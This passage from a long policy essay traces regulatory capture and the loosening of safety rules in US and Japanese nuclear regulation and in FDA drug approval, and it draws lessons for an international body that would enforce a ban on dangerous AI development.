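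The NRC held up new operating licences for about a year. It then required better control rooms, more training for operators and emergency plans for the surrounding area, and utilities had to alter half-built reactors. The industry also began to police itself. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at any one could turn the public against them all.

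As with medicines and banking, a disaster led the government to tighten regulation. Three Mile Island frightened people without killing large numbers of them, and the government was still able to respond. With a technology that could not be contained after its first accident, governments might never get such a warning.

The tightening eventually eased. In the 1980s the NRC limited its own power to order changes at existing plants by requiring that most changes substantially improve safety and justify their cost. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, threatened deep cuts unless the agency became less burdensome, and by 2000 it had a new inspection system that the industry preferred. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two against requiring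 plants to protect that equipment from the larger floods and earthquakes that newer studies had predicted.

### What the stricter rules cost

Writers on opposite sides of the nuclear debate agree that regulation made reactors more expensive. Charles Komanoff, a critic of the industry, calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the cost of building a kilowatt of nuclear capacity rose by 142% after inflation between plants finished in 1971 and those finished in 1978, compared with 68% for coal. He thought regulators had little choice, because as the number of reactors grew, each one had to become safer to keep the total risk of an accident from rising.

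In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, blamed changing rules for a fourfold increase in costs. When regulators changed a requirement during construction, workers had to tear out finished parts while the utility paid interest on an idle plant. Cohen thought the added safety was tiny compared with the harm from the coal that utilities burned instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen later estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by 2009, which implies that delays to safe reactors also caused deaths.

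Regulation explains only part of the increase in construction costs. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American costs were already rising steeply for reactors begun in the late 1960s. Orders for new reactors fell from about forty in 1973 to four in 1975, well before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that.

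The benefits are harder to measure. American reactors ran at less than 60% of their capacity around 1980 and have run at about 90% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns have become much rarer. Better training and maintenance probably contributed to both improvements, but the industry's own inspectors deserve some of the credit.

No American reactor has melted down since 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. If the yearly chance of a meltdown were one in 5,000 per reactor, the chance of a record this good would be 41%. At one in 20,000, it would be 80%. The record therefore cannot show whether stricter rules made reactors four times safer, although the difference would be valuable. Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at nearly $200 billion in 2016. If every meltdown cost that much, the fourfold improvement would save about $30 million per reactor each year,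 or $1.2 billion over 40 years. That would justify rules that added $1 billion to the price of a reactor, but not $3 billion. Much of the disagreement about overregulation is over numbers like these, which nobody knows accurately.

### A captured regulator in Japan

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed 1,167 people and had legal power to demand documents. It reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and that the power companies had captured their regulators. It documented several delays:

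- In 1993 a government safety panel decided that companies need not prepare for a long loss of all electricity, and asked the companies themselves to write the justification.
- After the government revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), put off its final safety review until 2016. It had not carried out the necessary reinforcement of the three oldest reactors when the earthquake struck.
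- NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but NISA did not order protection against it.
- NISA learned of measures that American plants had adopted after the terrorist attacks of 2001, which might have helped, and did not pass them on to the companies.

The commission also found that the companies resisted stricter standards because they feared the standards would force them to shut reactors and would help residents who were suing them. They lobbied through their trade federation to keep precautions voluntary. Few cases meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture as well as this one, because the commission could show what the industry wanted, what it did and how the regulator responded. But this evidence came out only after a catastrophe and a parliamentary investigation.

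Japan replaced NISA in 2012 with a more independent regulator, and most reactors stayed shut for years. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, which killed more people than the Fukushima accident had. After 2011 Japan had limited reactors to 60 years of operation, but a 2023 law loosened the limit by not counting some of the time they had spent shut down. One of the new regulator's five commissioners voted against the change.

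### Congress changes the regulator's mission

In the United States, pressure for looser rules grew again as electricity demand rose and start-ups proposed small, factory-built reactors. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules suited to new designs. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 went further, requiring the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reproduces the clause. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) reports that the act also cut licensing fees and created prizes for new technology.

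The act passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 as part of a bill about firefighting. Nearly everyone in Congress supported it, so its backers had no need to hide it in an unrelated bill. But it partly reversed the 1974 decision by requiring an agency created to deal only with safety to consider the industry's growth as well.

### Start-ups go to court

Some builders wanted to avoid the NRC altogether. Last Energy, founded in 2019, designs reactors that would produce about 20 megawatts, around a fiftieth of the output of a large plant. In December 2024 it joined Texas and Utah in suing the NRC. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Nuclear Startup Suing The NRC Is Asking For A Permit* (2026), the plaintiffs challenged a 1956 rule that requires a federal licence for every reactor, however small. They argued that the law covers only reactors that matter to national defence or public safety. By April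 2025 Louisiana, Florida, Arizona's legislature and two more start-ups, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, had joined the suit.

A victory for Last Energy would have narrowed a definition and so exempted the smallest reactors. Rivals with similar designs would have benefited too, which may explain why other start-ups joined.

The NRC first asked the court to dismiss the case. In June 2025 it joined the plaintiffs in asking for more time to reach a settlement. A month earlier, a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, had arrived at the agency. One person who attended a meeting with the representative told E&E News that he saw helping to settle the case as part of his job (*NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*). The court had not ruled by November 2026, when Freedom Bunker reported that the original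 states had all asked to leave the case. Last Energy had meanwhile applied to the NRC for permission to build a reactor in Texas.

### The president's orders

By then the companies had gained much of what they wanted elsewhere. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four orders on nuclear power. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reports that nuclear executives attended the ceremony, including the head of Constellation, the largest operator of American reactors, who complained about slow permits and "silly questions".

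In Executive Order 14300, Trump accused the NRC of protecting Americans from remote risks without regard for the downsides of such caution. He told it to propose a complete revision of its regulations within nine months and finish within 18, by 23 November 2026. The NRC would have to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and reconsider its radiation standards. For designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, it would have to speed up approval by looking only at new risks.

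Another order, 14301, let companies build test reactors with the Energy Department's approval instead of an NRC licence, although they would still need one to sell electricity commercially. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new small designs that had achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by November 2026, five of them through the Energy Department's programmes. These tests did not show whether the reactors could safely produce power for years.

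Trump also tightened his control over the regulator. A February 2025 order had already required the NRC to submit significant rules to the White House for review. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*. The investigation also found that more than 400 people had left the agency since Trump took office. At a meeting that summer, Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had come to the Energy Department through DOGE, told officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

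In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that the orders had compromised the NRC's independence. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made NRC chairman in January 2026, denies this. He said that the commission still made its own decisions and would not approve anything unsafe to meet a deadline (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

### The rules in late 2026

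The NRC missed the president's deadline for most of the important rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed about fifteen rules that the agency did not expect to finish until 2027, including those on small reactors, plant security, radiation and reactor licensing.

The NRC did finish some rules. One from the autumn of 2026 lets companies reuse data from Energy and Defense Department tests when they apply for commercial licences. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* lists Valar Atomics and Deep Fission among the rule's supporters and the Union of Concerned Scientists among its critics. After some commenters warned of lower standards, the NRC added a clause requiring applicants to still meet every existing safety requirement. On 3 November, the NRC also published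 a rule on licensing hearings. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the agency had dropped a proposal to restrict who could represent objectors without a lawyer.

On 17 November the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts. The committee will no longer routinely review applications to extend reactors' licences, and will lose its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the expected saving at about $390,000 a year. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

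The NRC's most disputed proposal would abolish the requirement that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC would rely instead on the fixed dose limits that already apply, with stronger precautions as doses approach them. A worker could also receive 10 rem in a year instead of 5, but no more than 25 in five years, according to WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Five years at the ordinary limit also add up to 25 rem, so this exception would mainly affect the timing of doses rather than the total allowed.

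Removing ALARA could matter more. Workers exposed at American reactors have typically received around 0.1 rem a year, far below the limit, so companies could allow doses to rise a great deal without breaking it. The industry's trade association says they won't, and companies have other reasons to keep doses low, since work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive.

Trump had called the scientific model behind ALARA flawed. The model holds that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, which grows in proportion to the dose. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the NRC still kept the model because the evidence did not support declaring any dose completely safe. The NRC thus accepted that lower doses are safer while proposing to abolish the general duty to reduce them. Supporters of the proposal answer that "reasonable"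 has no clear meaning and has forced companies to take ever more expensive precautions for very small gains.

### Who asked for what

| Who | What they wanted | Where they sought it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Energy, other start-ups and several states | No NRC licence for the smallest reactors | Federal court | No ruling, and the original states have asked to leave |
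| Start-ups with test reactors | Quick permission to run them | The president and the Energy Department | Five reactors have achieved criticality |
| Start-ups and established companies | Faster commercial licences | Congress and the president | Shorter reviews, with most new rules unfinished |
| Nuclear industry | An end to ALARA | The president, then the NRC | Proposed, with a final rule planned for 2027 |
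| AI companies | More electricity, soon | Contracts, investment and the Energy Department | Officials cite AI to justify the changes |

AI companies were mainly customers of the nuclear industry. Microsoft had agreed in 2024 to buy the power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island if Constellation reopened it, and Google and Amazon had made agreements with companies designing small reactors. Haughey (2026) reports in *Idaho's High Desert Becomes Hot Spot for Nuclear Power Revolution* that technology investors and the owners of large data centres have also pressed the Energy Department for faster approvals. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also chaired the reactor company Oklo until April 2025, and Chris Wright sat on its board before he became energy secretary. Oklo's test reactor was the fifth to reach criticality through the department's programmes.

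AI companies' demand for electricity made permission to build reactors more valuable and gave the government a popular reason to grant it. Trump named AI in his order, and Nieh gave AI and data centres as reasons for the new rules. None of this shows that AI companies asked for weaker radiation standards. New Jersey, which had effectively blocked new nuclear plants for 50 years, lifted its restrictions in April 2026. A technology ban could likewise come under pressure because another industry begins to need what the ban prohibits.

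### Were the changes capture?

Carpenter and Moss would need evidence of two things to call the changes capture: that policy had moved away from the public interest, and that the industry's efforts had helped to move it. Supporters can make a good case that policy has not moved away. An elected Congress voted almost unanimously to have the NRC take account of the benefits of nuclear power. In Gallup's polls, support for nuclear energy rose from 44% of Americans in 2016 to 61% in 2025. A small reactor holds far less radioactive material than a large one, and any reactor that replaces a coal plant reduces air pollution. Reviews can also be faster without being careless. TerraPower received a construction permit in 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) attributes partly to better project management. The NRC also did not simply obey, since it kept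 its radiation model and changed several proposals after public comment.

Critics can point out that the industry has got things it wanted for years, while workers and people living near reactors would bear any extra risk. Start-ups sued the regulator, and ProPublica describes them as well connected and increasingly influential over policy. The government has also weakened the people best placed to notice a mistake. It fired a commissioner, lost hundreds of experienced staff and narrowed the advisory committee's work to save a sum that is trivial compared with the cost of a reactor.

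The charge that regulatory capture led to faster licensing is unproven. The administration wanted more electricity and an advantage over foreign rivals, and might have issued much the same orders if no start-up had lobbied for them. Weakening the NRC's independence is harder to defend as serving the public, because people who disagree about radiation can still agree that someone other than the builder's allies should check the evidence. But this doesn't prove capture either, since a president who wants obedient agencies has his own reasons to weaken them. Capture by an industry and control by a politician who shares its aims can produce identical rules, and the documents that would show which one occurred may stay private for years, as they did in Japan.

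### Going over the regulator's head

The builders had little success when they dealt only with the NRC. In 2022 it rejected Oklo's first application for a commercial licence because the company had not supplied enough safety information. Builders made much more progress through people who could give the NRC orders, cut its staff or authorise reactors themselves. Senator Domenici had used the same kind of power, over the NRC's budget, in 1998.

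An amendment body could be just as exposed to capture. If its members represent governments, a builder can ask a careful delegate's government to send someone else instead of trying to persuade the delegate. Fixed terms would help only if governments could not recall their delegates early, and even then they might not be enough, since the NRC's commissioners had fixed terms too. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* protects its Director-General better, because removal requires two thirds of the council, but the council's members still answer to their own governments.

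The Energy Department's test programme let companies start reactors before the NRC had loosened its licensing rules, and the results can now support applications for commercial licences. If an AI guardian accepted research permits from a second authority, a banned technology might similarly get built even if the amendment body refused every exemption. The guardian would therefore have to treat experiments as seriously as commercial products.

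## Case history: the approval of medicines

The rules on medicines are closer in form to a technology ban than the rules on reactors are. An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so every applicant is like a would-be builder asking for an exemption from a ban. But the FDA approves about fifty new drugs in a typical year, whereas an amendment body guarding against a catastrophe might go years without receiving a request it should accept. A bad drug also mainly harms the people who take it, and the FDA can order it off the market.

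### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A 1938 law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but if officials raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling it. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the doctor who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was poor. She kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days, while Merrell complained to her superiors. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases were in the United States. In some of the American cases, the mother had taken samples from Merrell, which had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors as an experiment because the law allowed experimental use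 without approval.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, but by June 1962 the industry's allies had removed much of his bill. The *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July, and by October Congress had unanimously passed a stronger bill. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it, so an official's inaction no longer helped the applicant. This was an almost pure case of Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, since the scandal led Congress to pass a reform that the industry had nearly defeated.

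However, the scandal happened mostly abroad. Americans could see from other countries' mistakes what Kelsey had spared them, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. If an AI guardian enforced a ban everywhere, there would be no country without the ban for comparison, and a delegate who rightly refused an exemption might never be able to prove that the refusal was right.

People who thought the ban was too strict would also lack the comparison. After 1962, critics of the FDA pointed to useful drugs that British patients had received years before Americans. Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them.

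### Deadlines paid for by the industry

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and other countries approved 70% of new medicines first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). That year Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews, and in return the FDA promised to decide most applications by a deadline. It used the fees to hire reviewers. The median approval now takes 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs, and the United States approves about 70% of new medicines first. The Chamber, which lobbies for business, credits the fees with the whole improvement.

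The fees do not oblige the FDA to approve anything. "It does not buy yes," the consultant Steven Grossman said in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*. But the FDA's power to collect fees expires every five years, and Congress has tied its renewal to how well the agency meets its deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fees paid for about half the cost of reviewing new drugs in 2008, and for about two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs by the early 2020s. An official with doubts about a drug as its deadline approaches therefore has some reason to settle those doubts quickly.

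Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for signs of this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). They found that once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks before them. They then compared later safety problems in drugs approved within two months before a deadline and drugs approved at any other time. The odds that a company would withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the group near the deadline. Because withdrawals are rare, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds that a drug would later need a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, were 4.4 times as high. The late approvals included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

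The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he published his raw data, a 151-page memo and new figures.

| Version | Severe safety problems, approved near the deadline | Severe safety problems, approved at other times |
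|---|---|---|
| Original, 1993 to 2004 | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs |
| Corrected, 1993 to 2005 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If both groups had been equally risky, a gap this large would have occurred by chance only about one time in a hundred. At the lower rate, about four of the 88 drugs would have had severe problems, so the difference is nine drugs in 13 years.

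It is harder to tell whether the deadlines caused those problems. According to CTV News, Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Difficult applications also take longer, so drugs still under review near the deadline may have been riskier from the start. But the comparison group included drugs that had overrun their deadlines, and if difficulty alone explained the problems, those drugs should have been at least as troublesome. In a larger study in 2012, Carpenter and three colleagues found the same pattern, and some evidence that deadlines had cut short the last stage of deliberation.

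The faster reviews may still have been worth it. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that these reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. If so, an informed public would have accepted the deadlines, and the loosening was not premature. A net benefit on average would be less reassuring for a technology whose failures could be catastrophic.

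### Loosening that patients demanded

Patients and activists, as well as companies, wanted faster approvals. In the late 1980s AIDS killed nearly everyone who developed it, and the FDA had approved just one drug against it, AZT. In October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters from ACT UP and allied groups surrounded the FDA's headquarters, demanding access to experimental drugs and shorter trials. In *Impure Science* (1996), Steven Epstein describes how activists taught themselves enough virology and statistics to win seats on the committees that planned the research.

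The FDA let more patients take promising drugs before trials had finished. In 1992 it also created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For AIDS, this could be the number of immune cells in the blood, which researchers could measure long before they knew whether patients lived longer. The company must then complete a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

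It would be hard to call this capture. The activists fought the maker of AZT over its price and once chained themselves to a balcony at the New York Stock Exchange. They were also asking to take risks with their own lives. Some later asked for stricter rules. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, infuriated other activists by urging the FDA to require a larger trial before approving a new AIDS drug.

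Firms kept using the procedure after the emergency passed. Most accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs. Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) followed 46 approved uses of such drugs for more than five years and found that only 43% had shown a benefit to patients in the confirming trials. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. By 2019 a trial had failed to show any benefit, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023 because the FDA's process for removing it was so long. A conditional exemption from a technology ban would be safer if it lapsed automatically unless the builder proved its case in time.

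The federal right-to-try law of 2018 originated with the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank that had drafted a model law. About forty states adopted the model before Congress acted. The federal version lets patients with life-threatening illnesses who have run out of approved treatments take a drug that has passed only an early safety trial, without asking the FDA. Its campaigners believed in less government and acted in patients' name, but neither patients nor drug companies had much need for the law. Dozens of patient groups opposed it. The FDA was already granting about 99% of requests for experimental drugs, and the law does not compel companies to supply them, so few patients have used it.

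### Aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug later sold as Aduhelm, because early results suggested that they would fail. The company later concluded that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial, but the other still showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee of outside experts whether it could treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain.

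The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, reasoning that the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to judge that argument, and three of the committee's members resigned in protest.

The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce investigated the approval for 18 months and called the process "rife with irregularities" in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group citing the committees' report. They also worked together on a briefing document for the advisers who were supposed to check the evidence independently. The committees found that FDA officials had failed to record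 some contacts properly. They also found that the officials had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route and finished within about three weeks.

The FDA maintained that its officials had acted appropriately, but it had already begun making the changes the committees recommended, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm* reports that Biogen quoted an internal FDA review that had found nothing inappropriate in the early contacts.

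Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence of the company's intent and actions, and both are well documented. It is less clear whether those actions changed the decision, because patient groups were also pressing for approval and some officials seem to have wanted an Alzheimer's treatment as much as Biogen did. Working so closely with the company may have made it hard for those officials to notice how weak the evidence was, which would fit Kwak's idea of cultural capture.

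The insurers who would have had to pay for aducanumab acted as the check on it. Biogen launched the drug at $56,000 a year, according to The Hill's *House investigation faults FDA approval of Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* reports that insurers, including Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, refused to cover it, and that Biogen's chief executive resigned. Biogen halved the price, sold very little and took the drug off the market in 2024, saying it wanted to concentrate on other Alzheimer's treatments. The FDA never withdrew its approval. An amendment body could create a similar check by requiring every exempted builder to find an insurer willing to cover the damage, but for a catastrophic technology this would work only if the insurer refused before anyone built it.

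### Reputation as a defence

Carpenter has long argued that capture explains little of the FDA's history. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*, he points out that drug companies and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the powers the agency acquired. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he explains that history by officials' efforts to protect the FDA's standing with several audiences at once, including Congress, doctors, patients, journalists and the companies. Public trust in the agency makes politicians hesitate to overrule it, and companies are reluctant to offend the regulator that will decide on their next drug.

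Companies also gain from a strict regulator, because doctors prescribe new drugs more readily when they trust the FDA's judgment. Each company would like an easy review for its own drug but would lose if every drug got one. A technology ban would have this advantage only if the builder's customers cared about official approval, and a state that wanted a forbidden weapon would not care about it.

Carpenter tested his own view in *Corrosive Capture?* (2014), a chapter of the volume he edited with Moss. The industry did not create the FDA's powers, so he asks whether it has weakened them, and he treats the agency's autonomy and the industry's influence as "dueling forces". In an essay for ProMarket, he places capture on a spectrum and cites the FDA's regulation of medical devices as an example of weak capture. He adds that capture is not inevitable and that there is no agreed way to measure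 it.

Reputation protects an agency best against mistakes its audiences can see. Newspapers report on a patient killed by an approved drug, but rarely on one who died waiting for an unapproved drug. This usually makes officials cautious, which would help preserve a ban. The AIDS activists reversed this pressure by drawing attention to patients who died waiting. A builder could do the same by publicising people its technology might have saved, while no one would see the disaster the ban had prevented.

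### Staff and advisers with ties to the industry

By contrast, Jacobin's *How Big Pharma Turned FDA Approval Into a Rubber Stamp* (2025) argues that drug companies use their wealth to sway everyone involved in approving drugs, from patients and doctors to the FDA itself. It argues that medicines have become less safe and less effective as a result.

The FDA's staff often move to the companies they regulated, just as bank supervisors do. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the agency between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left, 15 later worked or consulted for the industry. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the hope of such a job could make a reviewer lenient. But companies also hire former reviewers for their knowledge, and a reputation for rigour may make someone more employable. Bien and Prasad didn't compare the reviewers' decisions,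 so their figures don't show whether the hope of an industry job influenced those decisions.

Evidence about outside advisers is more direct because their votes are public. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined almost 1,400 advisers who served between 1997 and 2011. Those with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for advisers with no ties. Advisers with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. This suggests that an amendment body short of independent experts may be safer choosing someone who has worked for many builders than someone tied to only one.

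However, advisers with conflicts of interest don't always change the result. When Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) recalculated votes without them, no majority changed sides. Companies may also pay advisers after the vote. The journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2018 that, of 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drugs it approved, 40 later received over $10,000 each from the makers of those drugs or their competitors. A rule that requires advisers to disclose only existing ties would not cover these payments.

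Aducanumab was also an unusual case. Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the FDA disagreed with its advisers 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, and that it was stricter than they were in three quarters of those cases. When advisers publish their reasons, it is embarrassing for a regulator to be more lenient than they were, but that did not stop the FDA from approving aducanumab in 2021.

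### Telling beneficiaries from paid allies

Most patient groups now take money from the industry. Matthew McCoy and colleagues (2017) studied 104 of the largest in the United States and found that at least 83% had accepted donations from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Sometimes the money pays for a campaign about a particular drug. After the FDA twice declined to approve flibanserin, a pill for low sexual desire in women, its maker helped fund Even the Score, a coalition that accused the agency of sexism. The FDA approved the pill in 2015. Some of the women who spoke in favor of the pill were sincere patients, and a company can pay for their travel without telling them what to say.

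An amendment body that ignored every group with industry money would therefore ignore many real beneficiaries. It could instead ask how often a group opposes what its funders want. Suppose half of all requests for exemptions are safe. An independent group supports 80% of the safe requests and 30% of the unsafe ones, while a group that depends on builders supports 95% and 90%. The independent group's support raises the chance that a request is safe from 50% to 73%, but the dependent group's support raises it only to 51%. The dependent group may believe everything it says, but its support carries almost no information because the group supports nearly every request.

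The Treatment Action Group would have passed this test in 1994, when it asked for a larger trial. A new group has no record to examine, so the amendment body could require it to disclose its income and could pay for its scientific advice, much as American states pay for consumer advocates. The body could also question randomly chosen patients directly, so that it would hear from witnesses a company had not selected.

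People who would really benefit from a technology are not entitled to decide alone whether to allow it if it endangers others. A dying patient who takes an untested drug accepts most of the risk personally. An exemption for a dangerous AI system that might find the same patient a cure would also expose everyone else to a risk they had not agreed to.

### Priority vouchers and the next fee agreement

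In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced vouchers that would cut a drug's review time from 10–12 months to one or two. The vouchers were for drugs that served national priorities, such as dealing with a public health crisis, lowering costs or moving manufacturing to the United States. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, complained that the programme was "shrouded in secrecy" and that political appointees were making the decisions, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. The FDA still rejected at least one drug that had a voucher, but Peter Stein, a former head of its Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS's *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*).

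RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that industry groups also asked for more openness. A voucher greatly benefits the company that gets it, but rivals may lose sales, so an industry that wants faster reviews in general can still object to favours for particular firms.

By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, but it had issued no new vouchers since Makary left in May. Companies could still apply, but anonymous sources told Reuters that their applications were not progressing, according to BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The FDA insisted that the pilot programme was continuing. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) reports that career scientists had regained control of review timing.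 Makary had created this shortcut without a new law, and it faded when he left. An amendment body's Director-General with similar discretion over technical revision could loosen a ban just as quickly, and a successor might be too late to reverse the change.

The agency has become weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026) reports that it has lost about 20% of its workforce and has only an acting commissioner, and that the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post on 17 November. Senators from both parties had questioned whether she would defy the president. At her hearing in September, Senator Chris Murphy said that the administration had eliminated 27% of advisory boards since January 2025, although the acting commissioner has brought back advisory meetings, according to BioSpace's *White House yanks Overton nomination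 hours before committee vote*. If the remaining reviewers have to meet the same deadlines, they will be under more of the pressure that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied.

The FDA and the industry have negotiated the next set of fees and deadlines, for October 2027 to September 2032. They talked for more than a year, alongside consultations with other interested groups, before the FDA published a draft in August 2026 and gave the public until 16 October to comment (Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026)). One proposal would reduce deadline pressure by letting the FDA extend a review once while a company responds to problems that inspectors found at its factory, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

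Congress has to renew the fees before 30 September 2027 or the FDA will lose much of its money. Legislators therefore treat the renewal as a bill that must pass, which makes it convenient for attaching other changes to drug regulation. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) advises companies to decide now which reforms they want. Builders would have a similar chance to seek changes every few years if an amendment body's technical staff depended on fees that governments had to keep renewing. A permanent levy on the industry, at a rate builders could not negotiate, would pay for the same experts without giving builders that chance.

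## Case history: banking rules

The American ban on selling unapproved medicines is still in force, but Congress has repealed a similar ban in banking. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies sell shares and bonds. Congress ended the separation after 66 years, but regulators had already opened much of investment banking to commercial banks. Since the 2008 financial crisis, Congress and the regulators have tightened and then loosened the rules on large banks much faster than that.

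### How the 1933 separation wore away

Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, and many people blamed bankers who had speculated in securities or sold bad ones to their own customers. *Glass-Steagall Act Modernization?* (Jackson, 1996) says the separation of commercial and investment banking was meant to keep banks sound, prevent self-dealing and limit speculation in shares.

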